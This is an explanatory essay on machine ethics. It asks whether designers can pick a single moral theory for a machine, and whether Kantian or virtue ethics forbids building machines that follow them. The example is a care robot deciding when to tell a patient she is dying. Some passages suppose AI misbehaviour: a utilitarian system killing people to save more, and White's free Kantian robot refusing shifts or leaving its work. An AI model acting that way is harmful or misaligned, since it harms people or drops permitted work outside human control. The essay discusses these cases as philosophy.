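# Choosing a moral theory for a machine: why no single theory can be settled on, and why each may forbid its own use

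## What it means to put a moral theory into a machine

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave morally, and it draws on both philosophy and computer science. One of its oldest proposals is to program a machine to follow a normative theory, meaning a general account of what makes acts right or wrong or of how one ought to live. Researchers have made some progress towards this. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 48 systems with some form of ethics that their designers had built or described in enough detail for others to build.

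There are two arguments against putting a moral theory into a machine. The plurality argument is that moral theories conflict and nobody has shown which is correct, so designers cannot select one. The self-prohibition argument is that a theory may forbid, or advise against, building a machine that follows it. Both arguments depend on the kind of machine, the content of the theories, and what it means for a machine to follow one.

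### Four grades of ethical agent

An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes morally significant choices using moral standards that its designers gave it or that it learned. Most writers classify such machines on a scale from the philosopher James Moor. The lowest grade in Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) is the ethical-impact agent, which is any machine whose actions do people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. The next grade is the implicit ethical agent, which has moral considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cash machine that pays out the right sum and an instrument that warns a pilot that the ground is near.

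Neither of these machines does any moral reasoning, but an explicit ethical agent does. It identifies morally relevant information in a variety of situations, works out what should be done, and finds a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do the same and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something). Moor gives normal adult humans as an example. He recommends that robot ethics aim at explicit agents, since full ones may never exist.

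Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between an implicit and an explicit agent may sometimes be one of degree, and he counts a machine as explicit even if it only acts as if it had general principles. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that one can doubt whether an autopilot is an agent at all.

The two arguments concern explicit and full agents, so they don't apply to a cash machine, whose designers need no theory of ethics to make it count banknotes correctly. They also don't cover every machine that handles moral questions. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens notes in *Out of Character* (2012) that worries about putting virtue ethics into machines do not necessarily apply to a program that only advises people and leaves the acting to them. White points out in *Autonomous Reboot* that Tonkens takes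 the goal of machine ethics to be an explicit agent, reliably ethical and without free will, but that an agent that met Kant's conditions for morality would have to be rational and free, and therefore a full agent.

### Three theories and a care robot

Suppose a care robot looks after a patient whose test results show that she has only months to live. She does not know this, and she is alone tonight. The robot can tell her now, withhold the news, or tell her in two days, when her family will be with her.

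Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the classic form as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, counting everyone, than any alternative open to the agent. Utilitarianism is the version that counts only well-being. Since nobody knows all the outcomes in advance, many consequentialists judge an act by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

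Some invented numbers show how this works for the robot. Suppose that telling the patient tonight has a 70 per cent chance of letting her put her affairs in order (worth +10) and a 30 per cent chance of throwing her into despair (−20). The expected value of telling her now is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Withholding the news counts as 0. If the robot waits for the family, she will take the news well (+10), but there is a 10 per cent chance that she loses consciousness first and never hears it (−30). Waiting then scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so the robot should wait. If the chance of her losing consciousness is 30 per cent instead, waiting scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and the robot should tell her tonight. A different estimate about her health is enough to change the verdict, even though the theory stays the same.

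Kantian ethics, which descends from Immanuel Kant, is a deontological theory, meaning that it judges acts by whether they conform to rules or duties. Kant's basic principle, the categorical imperative, has several formulations, and machine ethicists mostly work with two, which Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Computational Machine Ethics*. The first permits acting only on a principle that one could at the same time will as a universal law. The second requires treating humanity as an end and not merely as a means. If the patient asks the robot outright whether she is dying, a comforting lie fails both tests. It fails the first because, if every carer gave false comfort whenever the truth was painful, no patient would believe it. It fails the second because it takes from her the chance to decide how to spend the time she has left. A Kantian can allow the robot to wait two days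 before telling her, provided she has not asked and it does nothing to mislead her. Keeping the news from her for good is harder to defend, even without a spoken lie, because she would go on making plans without knowing the fact that matters most to them.

Virtue ethics takes good character and a flourishing life as the basis of ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue as a well-entrenched disposition to notice, value, feel, choose and act in certain characteristic ways, which goes much deeper than a habit such as drinking tea. Practical wisdom is the further ability to see what a virtue requires in a particular situation. A virtue ethicist would therefore ask what an honest, compassionate and wise nurse would do in the robot's place. Such a nurse would probably find out how much the patient wants to know and whom she wants with her when she hears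 it. The nurse might well wait for the family, but would not use their absence as an excuse to avoid a hard conversation. Virtue ethics gives no formula for these choices, and two good nurses could choose differently.

In the case as first described, all three theories can favour waiting. They give different verdicts if the patient asks her question tonight and the robot estimates that a soothing lie would turn out better than the truth. A utilitarian who counts only her well-being and that of the people around her will approve the lie, at least if it has no wider effects. A Kantian will forbid it. A virtue ethicist will look for an answer that is both truthful and kind and, if there is none, will have to say which virtue takes priority. Consequentialists may also disagree with one another, because some count false belief as bad in itself and so see a reason for the robot not to lie even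 when the lie causes no pain.

### What it is to follow a theory

The calculation above treated the theory as a set of working instructions. Many consequentialists would object. They distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right whether or not anyone thinks about it when acting, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. The simplest form of consequentialism, as *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes it, uses the calculation of consequences as both, but the two can differ. Bench-Capon (2019) recalls in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* that Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, did not expect people to do the calculation before every moral judgement. The philosopher Brad Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should prescribe a procedure in which rules dominate.

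In the ward, calculating outcomes takes time and the robot's estimates may be wrong. Worse, a patient who knows that the robot decides each time whether to lie to her has no reason to believe anything it tells her. So a robot with the plain rule "do not deceive patients" may produce better outcomes than one that tries to produce the best outcome on every occasion. *Types of Utilitarianism* treats rules such as "don't lie" as guidelines that a utilitarian should almost always follow in practice, for the sake of the results.

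"A machine that follows utilitarianism" can mean a machine that computes expected well-being, or one that obeys rules its designers chose because they expect those rules to increase well-being. The second kind may contain no utilitarian reasoning. Bench-Capon deliberately works with agents of this second kind, in which the moral theory belongs to the designers and the machine need only behave well. Such a machine could be Kantian in the sense that Kantians wrote its rules, but it would not obey them out of respect for the moral law, as Kant required. Whether an argument against "Kantian machines" or "utilitarian machines" succeeds may depend on which kind its author has in mind.

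### Programming a theory and learning from examples

Designers also have to get the standards into the machine. One way is top-down design, in which they encode a theory in software and use it to rank the machine's options. The care robot would hold a description of the patient's situation, a list of possible acts, and a formula or set of rules for comparing them. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) identifies two difficulties. Philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible acts, or none at all, and some seem impossible to compute because the consequences of any act continue indefinitely. Researchers have still tried, and Zhong and colleagues list several systems that model Kant's categorical imperative and several more that apply utilitarianism to single acts. In 2019 Bench-Capon knew of few if any agents based on virtue ethics, but by 2025 Zhong and colleagues could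 cite seven papers on them.

In bottom-up design, the machine learns from cases rather than from a theory that someone has written down. It might learn, for instance, from thousands of records of how experienced nurses broke bad news, each with a judgement of how well the nurse did it. Zhong and colleagues class two techniques as bottom-up, among others: supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Hybrid designs combine top-down and bottom-up approaches, for example by letting a machine learn within limits its designers have set.

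Current language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire their moral behaviour mostly from the bottom up. Developers first train a network to predict large amounts of human writing, and it learns much about how people talk about right and wrong. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its replies by people or other models. Some developers also write principles in ordinary prose and train the model to apply them. This adds a top-down element, and developers could include a normative theory among the principles. A care robot that ran on such a model could count as an explicit agent under Moor's "as if" clause, even though no engineer could point to the code that contains its ethics.

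### The two arguments, step by step

The plurality argument runs as follows.

1. To put a single normative theory into an artificial moral agent, designers must select it from among its rivals, and they need a good reason for the selection.
2. The rival theories conflict about some of the choices that the machine will face.
3. Nobody has shown which theory is correct.
4. When theories conflict and nobody has shown which is correct, designers have no good reason to select one over the others.
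5. Therefore designers cannot justifiably select any single theory for the machine.

The second premise depends on cases like the patient's question about whether she is dying. The third premise describes the state of moral knowledge and does not imply that there is no correct theory, so someone who firmly believes in moral truth can accept the whole argument. The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, because people often act on views they cannot prove.

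The self-prohibition argument is shorter. It takes one theory at a time, here called T.

1. Designers may put a normative theory into a machine only if that theory permits them to create the machine.
2. T does not permit designers to create a machine that follows T.
3. Therefore designers may not put T into a machine.

The first premise is that the theory put into a machine must also permit the creation of that machine. Tonkens calls this consistency requirement the "ethical consistency constraint". It applies the same theory to what the robot does at the bedside and to what the engineers did when they made a robot of that kind. A Kantian robot might treat every patient impeccably and still fail the requirement if making it were wrong under Kantian ethics. The engineers do not have to believe the theory themselves. The second premise needs separate support for each theory, and Tonkens has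 argued for it in the cases of Kantian ethics and virtue ethics.

The two arguments are independent. If philosophers proved that Kantian ethics is correct, the third premise of the plurality argument would be false and designers would know which theory to pick, but they would still have to find out whether Kantian ethics permits them to build a Kantian machine. If instead every theory permitted building machines that follow it, the self-prohibition argument would fail for all of them, but the designers of the care robot would still not know which theory should govern its answer to the patient.

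The arguments can also interact, because if exactly one theory permitted its own use in a machine, the consistency requirement would rule out all the others. That would give designers a reason to use the remaining theory, though not evidence that it is true.

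## The case that no single theory can be chosen

According to the plurality argument, designers cannot justifiably build any single moral theory into a machine. On the epistemic version, this is because nobody knows which theory is true. On the political version, designers must not impose a theory on people who reasonably reject it, even if it is true. On the pluralist version, no single theory captures everything that matters. Each version depends on a different premise, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

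### The epistemic version

The epistemic version needs the premise that designers should not select a theory until somebody has shown that it is correct. Nobody seems to have shown this for any theory. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* describes the main theories as often equally defensible but mutually exclusive, and says none has been convincingly shown to defeat the rest. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), there is also no consensus on the nature of morality, the key moral values, or how to decide between competing ethical rules in a particular situation.

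*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) found no consensus on which moral theory suits any particular domain, such as health care or transport, so giving the machine a narrower job does not settle the choice. Designers also can't settle it by building several machines and testing which does best, because they would need to know the right answers to judge the results. Nallur reports that many researchers count a machine as a success if it resolves a moral dilemma in a particular way. One of Nallur's examples is an emergency system that has to choose between a wounded adult with a good chance of recovery and children whose chances may be worse. A tester who wants to save as many lives as possible and a tester who thinks children come first could disagree about whether the same machine had passed.

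D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, explains why designers who doubt a moral theory must also doubt a machine built on it. To be confident that a machine follows true morality, designers must be confident that its rules are correct, that their method of instilling the rules worked, that the machine can apply them to concrete cases, and that it can approximate the result when it cannot apply them directly. They can be no more confident in the machine than they are that all four conditions hold. Suppose a designer is 50 per cent sure of the theory and 90 per cent sure of each later condition, given that the earlier ones hold. The designer can then be at most 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36 per cent, sure of the machine. Better engineering could bring this figure close to 50 per cent but no higher.

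### The political version

Even if the designers of the care robot believe in utilitarianism and are right, a patient who believes on religious grounds that lying is always wrong could still object to a robot that would lie to her for her own good. John Rawls made a similar point about political power. He argued that citizens who reason carefully in free societies will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, so a state should justify its basic use of power in terms that all of them could reasonably accept.

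This idea applies to machines only if designers exercise a comparable power when they choose a machine's moral theory, and if such power needs a justification that the people under it could reasonably accept. The scale on which companies sell machines lends some support to the comparison. A nurse with odd moral views affects her own patients, but *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* points out that machines with a programming fault fail systematically when many people use them. Some researchers decline to pick a single theory for a related reason. They do not think it is their place to do so (*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, 2023).

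The political version applies to fewer cases than the epistemic one. It gives little reason to object to a Catholic hospice that uses a robot with Catholic ethics, if every patient knew this when choosing the hospice and could have gone elsewhere. It also allows for agreement on conduct. Patients who disagree about Kant may all accept a robot that never lies to them, and designers could then justify that rule to everyone without justifying the theory behind it. The demand for a justification everyone could accept is also itself a moral principle, and some people reject it. Anyone who relies on the political version has to explain why this principle may govern machines when other contested principles may not.

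### The pluralist version

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude from their survey of machine ethics that human morality is too complex for any single classical theory to capture. In the ward, it seems to matter that the patient does not suffer needlessly, that nobody deceives her, and that whoever brings the news is kind. A pluralist holds that none of these considerations can be reduced to another. On this view, utilitarianism goes wrong when it values honesty only for its results, and Kantian ethics goes wrong when it gives the patient's suffering no weight against the ban on lying.

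This version conflicts with the epistemic one. Anyone who says that every single-principle theory is incomplete claims to know a good deal about morality, while the epistemic version relies on how little anybody knows. Pluralists also have a theory of their own. W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, any of which can give way to a weightier one. If Ross was right, designers could build machines that follow his theory, and researchers have already built some. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* replies that there is no good reason to believe Ross's theory is better than its rivals either. That reply is fair, but it relies on the epistemic version.

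Moral particularists go further than Ross. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that moral thought does not depend on principles, because morally relevant facts combine in ways that vary too much from case to case for any general principle to capture. If Dancy is right, giving the machine more principles will not fix its moral judgment.

### What philosophers believe

The best evidence on how far experts disagree comes from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, which surveyed academic philosophers in October and November 2020. The organisers invited 7,685 people, and 1,785 of them (23 per cent) completed the survey. One question asked whether they favoured deontology, consequentialism or virtue ethics. Respondents could accept a view or merely lean towards it, and could endorse more than one. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for the 1,741 who answered:

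| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

No theory comes close to a majority. About 66 per cent of respondents endorsed exactly one of the three, and about 15 per cent endorsed a combination. The rest gave other answers, including 31 people who wrote in pluralism and 23 who wrote in particularism. It is hard to tell from this how many respondents are convinced pluralists, because someone who leans towards both deontology and virtue ethics may think that each captures part of the truth or may simply be undecided. If we take those who chose a single theory at their word, at most about a third of respondents could be pluralists.

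D'Alessandro notes that virtue ethics is the most popular of the three theories among philosophers in general, but deontology is the most popular among those who specialise in ethics. Opinion shows little sign of settling. Philosophers who had also answered an earlier survey in 2009 moved about four percentage points towards virtue ethics and four away from consequentialism, relative to the other options. The survey covered mainly the English-speaking profession and included no questions from non-Western traditions, so it probably understates the range of moral views that a machine's users hold.

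These figures support the claim that nobody has shown which theory is correct, at least to the satisfaction of other philosophers. They do not show that the arguments for the three theories are equally good. The epistemic version also assumes that there is a moral truth to be ignorant of. In the survey, about 62 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral truths, and 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards its denial. If the minority is right, there is no correct theory for designers to discover, and the political version becomes the more important one.

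### Disagreement within each theory

Designers who settle on utilitarianism anyway must still decide what well-being is. Hedonists say it is pleasant experience, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists say that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. In the PhilPapers survey, 13 per cent of those who answered favoured hedonism, 19 per cent desire satisfaction and 53 per cent an objective list. When the dying patient asks for the truth, a robot that follows hedonism will favour the soothing lie if it makes her remaining months more pleasant. A robot that counts satisfied desires will consider how much she wants to know. A robot with knowledge on its objective list has a reason to tell her even if she would be happier not knowing.

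The designers must also decide whose well-being counts. Many utilitarians would include every conscious being, so a robot that orders the ward's meals would need a position on whether fish are conscious. Philosophers disagree about which beings are. In the PhilPapers survey, 89 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some cats are conscious. The figure was 65 per cent for fish, 39 per cent for future AI systems and 35 per cent for flies.

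Another question is whether to add well-being up or average it. Suppose a planning system advises a health ministry that serves 1,000 citizens, each with a well-being of 70. The ministry can spend its budget on better care, which would raise everyone to 80, or on fertility treatment, which would leave the existing citizens at 70 and lead to the birth of 200 children, each with a well-being of 60.

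| Policy | Existing citizens | Children | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better care | 1,000 at 80 | none | 80,000 | 80 |
| Fertility treatment | 1,000 at 70 | 200 at 60 | 82,000 | 68.3 |

Total utilitarianism recommends fertility treatment, and average utilitarianism recommends better care. The designers cannot easily resolve this conflict by choosing the version that sounds more sensible, because each has consequences that most people find hard to accept. By the total standard, a population of 80,001 people whose lives are barely worth living, at a well-being of 1 each, is better than one of 1,000 people at 80. By the average standard, adding a child with a good life of 75 to a population at 80 makes things worse. The same standard counts adding someone whose life scores −5 as an improvement if everyone else is so miserable that their lives score −10.

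The total and average standards rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, since the average is then the total divided by a constant. A bedside robot may therefore never need to choose between them, but a system that advises on housing, climate or fertility policy may have to choose from the start.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism*, call such open choices the "free variables" of consequentialism. Another is how good an act's consequences must be. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* contrasts the usual demand for the best outcome with satisficing, on which an act is right if its consequences are good enough. In the first version of the care-robot example, telling the patient tonight had an expected value of 1, withholding the news 0, and waiting for her family 6. A maximising robot waits for the family, while a satisficing robot that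 counts any expected value of 0 or more as good enough may do any of the three.

Rules for handling risk also differ. The maximin rule, which Rawls used in his theory of justice, compares options by their worst possible results. The worst results were −20 for telling her tonight, 0 for withholding the news and −30 for waiting, so a maximin robot would never tell her. The economist John Harsanyi objected that people who followed this rule consistently could not leave the house, because something terrible might always happen outside. Three accounts of well-being, two ways of combining it, two standards of how much is enough and two attitudes to risk already give 24 possible machines, most of which would count as utilitarian or nearly so.

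Kantian designers face similar decisions. They must decide how specific a principle should be before the robot tests whether everyone could follow it. "Lie whenever the truth is painful" fails the test, but "lie to a dying patient who is alone at night and has no means of checking" is so narrow that general trust might survive if everyone followed it. Most Kantians would reject the second principle as rigged to pass, but a programmer would need a rule for identifying rigged principles. Designers must also decide whether anything can override a duty. An absolute ban on harming innocent people would apply even if harming one of them would save a whole country. Moderate deontologists allow exceptions when enough is at stake, so designers who adopt their view must specify how much is enough.

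Virtue ethics leaves wider gaps because it offers fewer rules. D'Alessandro writes that it has no widely accepted formulation that would make it easy to predict what a machine would do where safety is at issue. If designers instead let the robot learn from virtuous nurses, they have to choose the nurses, and a hospital that values frankness would choose different people from one that values gentleness.

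### Brundage's objections

Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argues that machine ethics cannot guarantee ethical behaviour because of the nature of ethics, the computational limits of machines and the complexity of the world. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* describes how Brundage applies this argument to a utilitarian machine. Rival theorists have long criticised utilitarianism for how it treats population size, for neglecting how fairly well-being is distributed, and for adding up gains and losses across different people. It also clashes with strong moral intuitions. One of several safety objections to particular theories is that a powerful utilitarian system might kill some people to save more.

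Brundage's example of a clash with intuition is the footbridge case, in which one can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. A simple utilitarian will push him. In a companion case, one can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, and the simple utilitarian will turn it. In the PhilPapers survey, 63 per cent of philosophers favoured turning the trolley and 13 per cent opposed it, but only 22 per cent favoured pushing the man and 56 per cent opposed it. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why people treat them differently. This gives the pluralist version some support, though a utilitarian can reply that the intuition against pushing is a mistake.

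The objections about computation and complexity do not support the plurality argument, because they would remain even if everyone knew that utilitarianism was true. To maximise expected well-being, a machine must estimate probabilities and measure everyone's gains and losses on a common scale. In the ward, this means comparing the patient's despair with her daughter's regret at having arrived too late. Faster computers do not supply such a scale. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that these difficulties are less severe for machines with narrow tasks.

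Brundage sets a high standard by asking for a guarantee. No hospital can guarantee the conduct of its nurses, and Brundage accepts that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations. Brundage also claims in the same paper that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society, which is harder to dismiss. For instance, a hospital might buy perfectly ethical robots to lay off most of its nurses, and the robots' ethics would not prevent this.

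### Stenseke on the use of normative ethics

In *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines* (2023), the philosopher Jakob Stenseke argues that normative theories work in human life because people bring certain moral resources to them. In Stenseke's view, machines lack the resources that would justify using any normative theory, and will continue to lack them for the foreseeable future.

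In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out that philosophers developed their theories for human agents who already understand right and wrong and share many considered judgements, such as that murder is wrong except in exceptional circumstances. Moral dilemmas are hard for people because every option violates one of these judgements. A machine that lacks these judgements has trouble with questions that no philosopher would bother to ask. Their example is the "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake.

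A nurse who takes a course on utilitarianism already knows that she should not shout at dying patients. The theory may help her think about a hard case or notice a prejudice, and if it recommends something monstrous, she will doubt the theory. A robot that has only the theory has no basis for doubting it. So a theory can help people reflect and still be a bad set of instructions for a machine. This objection would apply even if every philosopher were a utilitarian.

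The force of this argument depends on the machine. It is strongest against top-down systems, which have little besides the theory to go on. Language models, which learn from human writing, can tell a killing from a harmless act, and D’Alessandro notes that they have shown promise at sorting acts into the categories that deontologists use. It is much less clear whether they hold considered judgements in the relevant sense, or could use them to correct a theory. Stenseke proposes studying how norms work within human practices and designing machines that help those practices to flourish. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke 2025) accordingly recommends building moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the practice in which each will work.

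### Do the theories agree in practice?

Defenders of top-down design can reply that the theories lead to the same conclusions in most everyday cases. Under all of them, the care robot should bring water to a thirsty patient, keep her records private and not steal her purse. Some philosophers also expect deeper agreement. Derek Parfit compared Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists (who base morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject) to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

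No one seems to have published a count of how often the theories would lead a machine to different ordinary decisions. The PhilPapers survey offers some indirect evidence. No theory of ethics attracted more than 37 per cent of respondents, yet 82 per cent thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. Followers of different theories must be agreeing on these questions. Respondents agreed much less about eating animals, with 48 per cent accepting meat, 26 per cent accepting only other animal products, and 18 per cent rejecting both. All three are long-standing public disputes, so agreement about everyday conduct is probably higher.

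People who hold different moral theories may agree, however, for reasons unrelated to those theories. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Shulman and colleagues reject the argument that, since consequentialist theories seem to recommend similar acts, machines with different consequentialist theories would behave alike. They cite research in moral psychology which finds that people mostly reach moral verdicts by unconscious intuition and construct the justification afterwards. If so, a Kantian nurse and a utilitarian nurse may treat patients alike mainly because they share the same intuitions. A machine that acts on the explicit theory alone would lack any intuition its designers had not written down, so it might depart from ordinary conduct in cases where no human follower of the theory ever has.

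Even a very high rate of agreement among moral theories would leave many disputed choices. Suppose 10,000 care robots each make 100 morally significant choices a day, and the theories agree about 99.9 per cent of them. That leaves 1,000 disputed choices every day. These are unlikely to be trivial, since the theories diverge most visibly over lying, killing and sacrificing one person for others. More capable machines will also face options that no human has had, and everyday agreement is a poor guide to those.

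Still, if designers could recognise the disputed cases in advance, they could let the robot act alone where the theories agree and have it call a nurse where they disagree. The patient's question about whether she is dying would then go to the nurse. This design does not require choosing a single theory, so the reply limits how far the plurality argument undermines machine ethics, though it does not refute the argument.

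### Could one theory still be the best supported?

One moral theory can be better supported than the rest even when people disagree about which one it is. Doctors disagree about treatments, but a hospital still has to treat its patients on the best evidence available. If the case for Kantian ethics is somewhat stronger than the case for its rivals, designers have a reason to select it, even though they cannot prove it. As it stands, the epistemic version rests on the assumption that designers have no good reason to choose a theory they cannot prove. That standard is too strict, and hardly anyone applies it to other practical decisions.

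Defenders of the epistemic version can lower the standard and say that designers may rely on one theory only if its lead over the others is large enough to justify the risk of being wrong. Suppose a designer has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.4 in Kantian ethics, 0.3 in consequentialism and 0.3 in virtue ethics. Kantian ethics is then the best supported theory, but the designer still thinks it is more likely to be false than true. Whether the designer should follow Kantian ethics alone or give some weight to the others depends on how one should act under moral uncertainty, and philosophers have proposed several methods for doing so.

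It is also unclear how designers would establish which theory is ahead. A head count of philosophers does not measure the strength of arguments, and the most popular theory among philosophers in general is not the most popular among specialists in ethics. The designers would have to judge the arguments themselves, and competent judges may disagree. In a PhilPapers survey, 70 per cent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If that is right, one company could reasonably find Kantian ethics best supported while another reasonably preferred utilitarianism, and each would have an adequate answer to the epistemic version. But the patient in the ward may have considered the same arguments and reasonably rejected both theories, in which case the political version would still give her grounds to object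 to either company's robot.

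## The case that Kantian ethics and virtue ethics forbid machines built to follow them

According to the self-prohibition argument, even if the designers of the care robot settle on a theory, they must still find out whether it allows them to build the robot. Tonkens argues that neither Kantian ethics nor virtue ethics allows this. He relies on the consistency requirement, which is open to doubt, but his reading of the two theories matters even to designers who reject that requirement. A Kantian engineer who builds a machine that Kantian ethics forbids acts wrongly by her own standards, whichever theory she builds the machine to follow.

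### Tonkens on Kantian machines

Tonkens's 2009 argument about Kantian ethics begins with what Kant required of moral agents. In a passage that White quotes, Tonkens writes that moral actions conform to the categorical imperative and are done out of duty by rational and free agents. A care robot that tells the patient the truth because its program leaves it no alternative meets only the first of these conditions. Kant would call its will heteronomous, meaning that something other than its own reason determines what it does.

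A free agent, it seems, must be able to act wrongly. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* gives the usual reason. An agent can experience the moral law as an "ought" only if it can disobey, and nobody can hold an agent accountable under a law it does not experience this way.

1. A Kantian agent must be rational and free, and must therefore be able to act wrongly.
2. Machine ethicists want a machine that cannot act wrongly.
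3. If their machine is not free, it is not a Kantian agent.
4. If it is free, they violate the categorical imperative by building it for human purposes.
5. If it is free, they also owe it respect and rights that they do not mean to grant.
6. Therefore machine ethicists either fail to build a Kantian agent or act wrongly by Kantian standards.

Tonkens supports the second premise by describing the goal as "to create an ethical robot, not one who sometimes acts ethically". His example is a military robot that could not hold its fire after a sound order to shoot. A hospital would probably want the same reliability from a care robot, since it would not buy one that might choose to frighten a patient out of spite.

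Tonkens thinks the makers of a free machine violate two formulations of the categorical imperative. They violate the formula of humanity because all their reasons for making the machine serve human ends, so they treat it merely as a means from the moment they conceive of it. They violate the formula of universal law because they break a law by making the machine yet require the machine to obey that law, in effect exempting themselves from it.

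The rights in the fifth premise follow from Kant's view that rational and free beings have dignity. Tonkens infers that a Kantian machine would deserve respect from all other moral agents and a status like that of human beings. He thinks people should refuse machines this status by default, and that anyone who wants to grant it must give reasons. He also describes a worst case, in which the machine applies the moral law to its own origin and concludes that its existence is morally abhorrent. White imagines it waking every morning disgusted with itself and able to end the disgust only by destroying itself. Since Kant generally forbade suicide, it is doubtful that the machine would be permitted to do this.

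The worst case does not follow as easily as Tonkens suggests. A woman who learns that her father tricked her mother into having a child has reason to condemn what he did, but not to find her own existence abhorrent. On Kant's view, she has the same dignity as anyone else. A robot that reasoned well about Kantian ethics could likewise distinguish its makers' wrongdoing from its own worth.

The charge about universal law also adds little on its own. The makers are hypocrites only if making the machine breaks the moral law, and Tonkens's main reason for thinking it does is that they use the machine merely as a means. The argument therefore depends mostly on the word "merely". A patient uses her nurse as a means to recovery, and Kant has no objection if she also respects the nurse as a person with ends of her own. Some parents have a second child to keep the first one company. Most people would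 judge them by how they treat the child afterwards, and one could judge the makers of a robot the same way.

Pruss (2026) defends a stricter view that would rule out this comparison. He argues that people make artifacts to serve their own purposes, so anyone who makes an artificial person treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this holds even if the maker's only purpose is for the new person to live its own free life, because the maker has no right to impose any purpose on it. He also objects that designers control a digital person by setting its basic purposes in life. Parents have hopes for their children and influence them greatly, but they do not set their basic purposes. The main dispute is whether this difference is large enough to make creating a digital person wrong when having a child is not.

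### White's defence of Kantian machines

White accepts the first two premises and denies the fourth. He thinks Tonkens has left out conscience, which White regards as arguably the core of Kant's moral theory. Kant wrote that people should do nothing that may tempt others into deeds their conscience would later condemn, and that someone who has followed conscience has done all anyone can demand. White infers that engineers need not violate the categorical imperative if they build the machine in good conscience and then let it live as an end in itself, following its own conscience. Such a machine would have no reason for self-disgust.

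This reply may show only that the engineers are blameless. Someone can examine her conscience carefully and still be mistaken about what duty requires, so a clear conscience does not prove that building the machine is permissible. The other half of White's condition is a better answer to Tonkens, because if the makers leave the machine free to pursue its own ends, it is much harder to say they treat it merely as a means.

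White also draws on the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that Kantian ethics may require people to build moral robots. Versenyi started from the same two formulations as Tonkens. In his view, a moral agent is an end in itself, whatever body it has. The moral law requires people to pursue moral ends, which are wider than human ends, and robots that acted morally would advance those ends. People who could build such robots but refused would neglect one of their natural gifts, and nobody can will such neglect as a universal law.

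The last step recalls Kant's example of a man who lets his talents rust. Kant treated developing one's talents as an imperfect duty, which leaves people a good deal of choice about how to fulfil it. A woman who could become a surgeon or a violinist does no wrong by choosing the violin. Versenyi's argument therefore supports a permission to build moral robots much better than a duty to do so. In *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, Benossi and Bernecker argue for a position incompatible with such a duty: robots cannot meet Kant's standards for moral agency, and people may keep them from becoming moral agents because the intention behind doing so accords with respect for human life and its rational nature.

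White's position is a problem for anyone who wants a reliable machine. Versenyi conceded that a perfectly safe Kantian robot is "not even a theoretical possibility", because its builders would have to give it almost infinite knowledge of what benefits or harms people in any conceivable situation. He proposed giving robots the same moral structure as human beings instead. White agrees with Tonkens that a perfectly reliable, rule-bound machine is contrary to Kant's ethics, and he questions whether machine ethicists should pursue one. He also argues that people must grant rights to machines of the right kind. On White's view, the hospital could have a Kantian care robot, but the robot would be free to make mistakes, refuse a shift or leave nursing.

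### Kantian rules without a Kantian agent

Other researchers still favor a reliable machine but drop the claim that it is a Kantian agent. They point out that a computer seems able to apply Kant's test for maxims, his term for principles of action. *Deontological Machine Ethics* describes how a machine might classify possible acts as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by testing the maxim behind each act for consistency.

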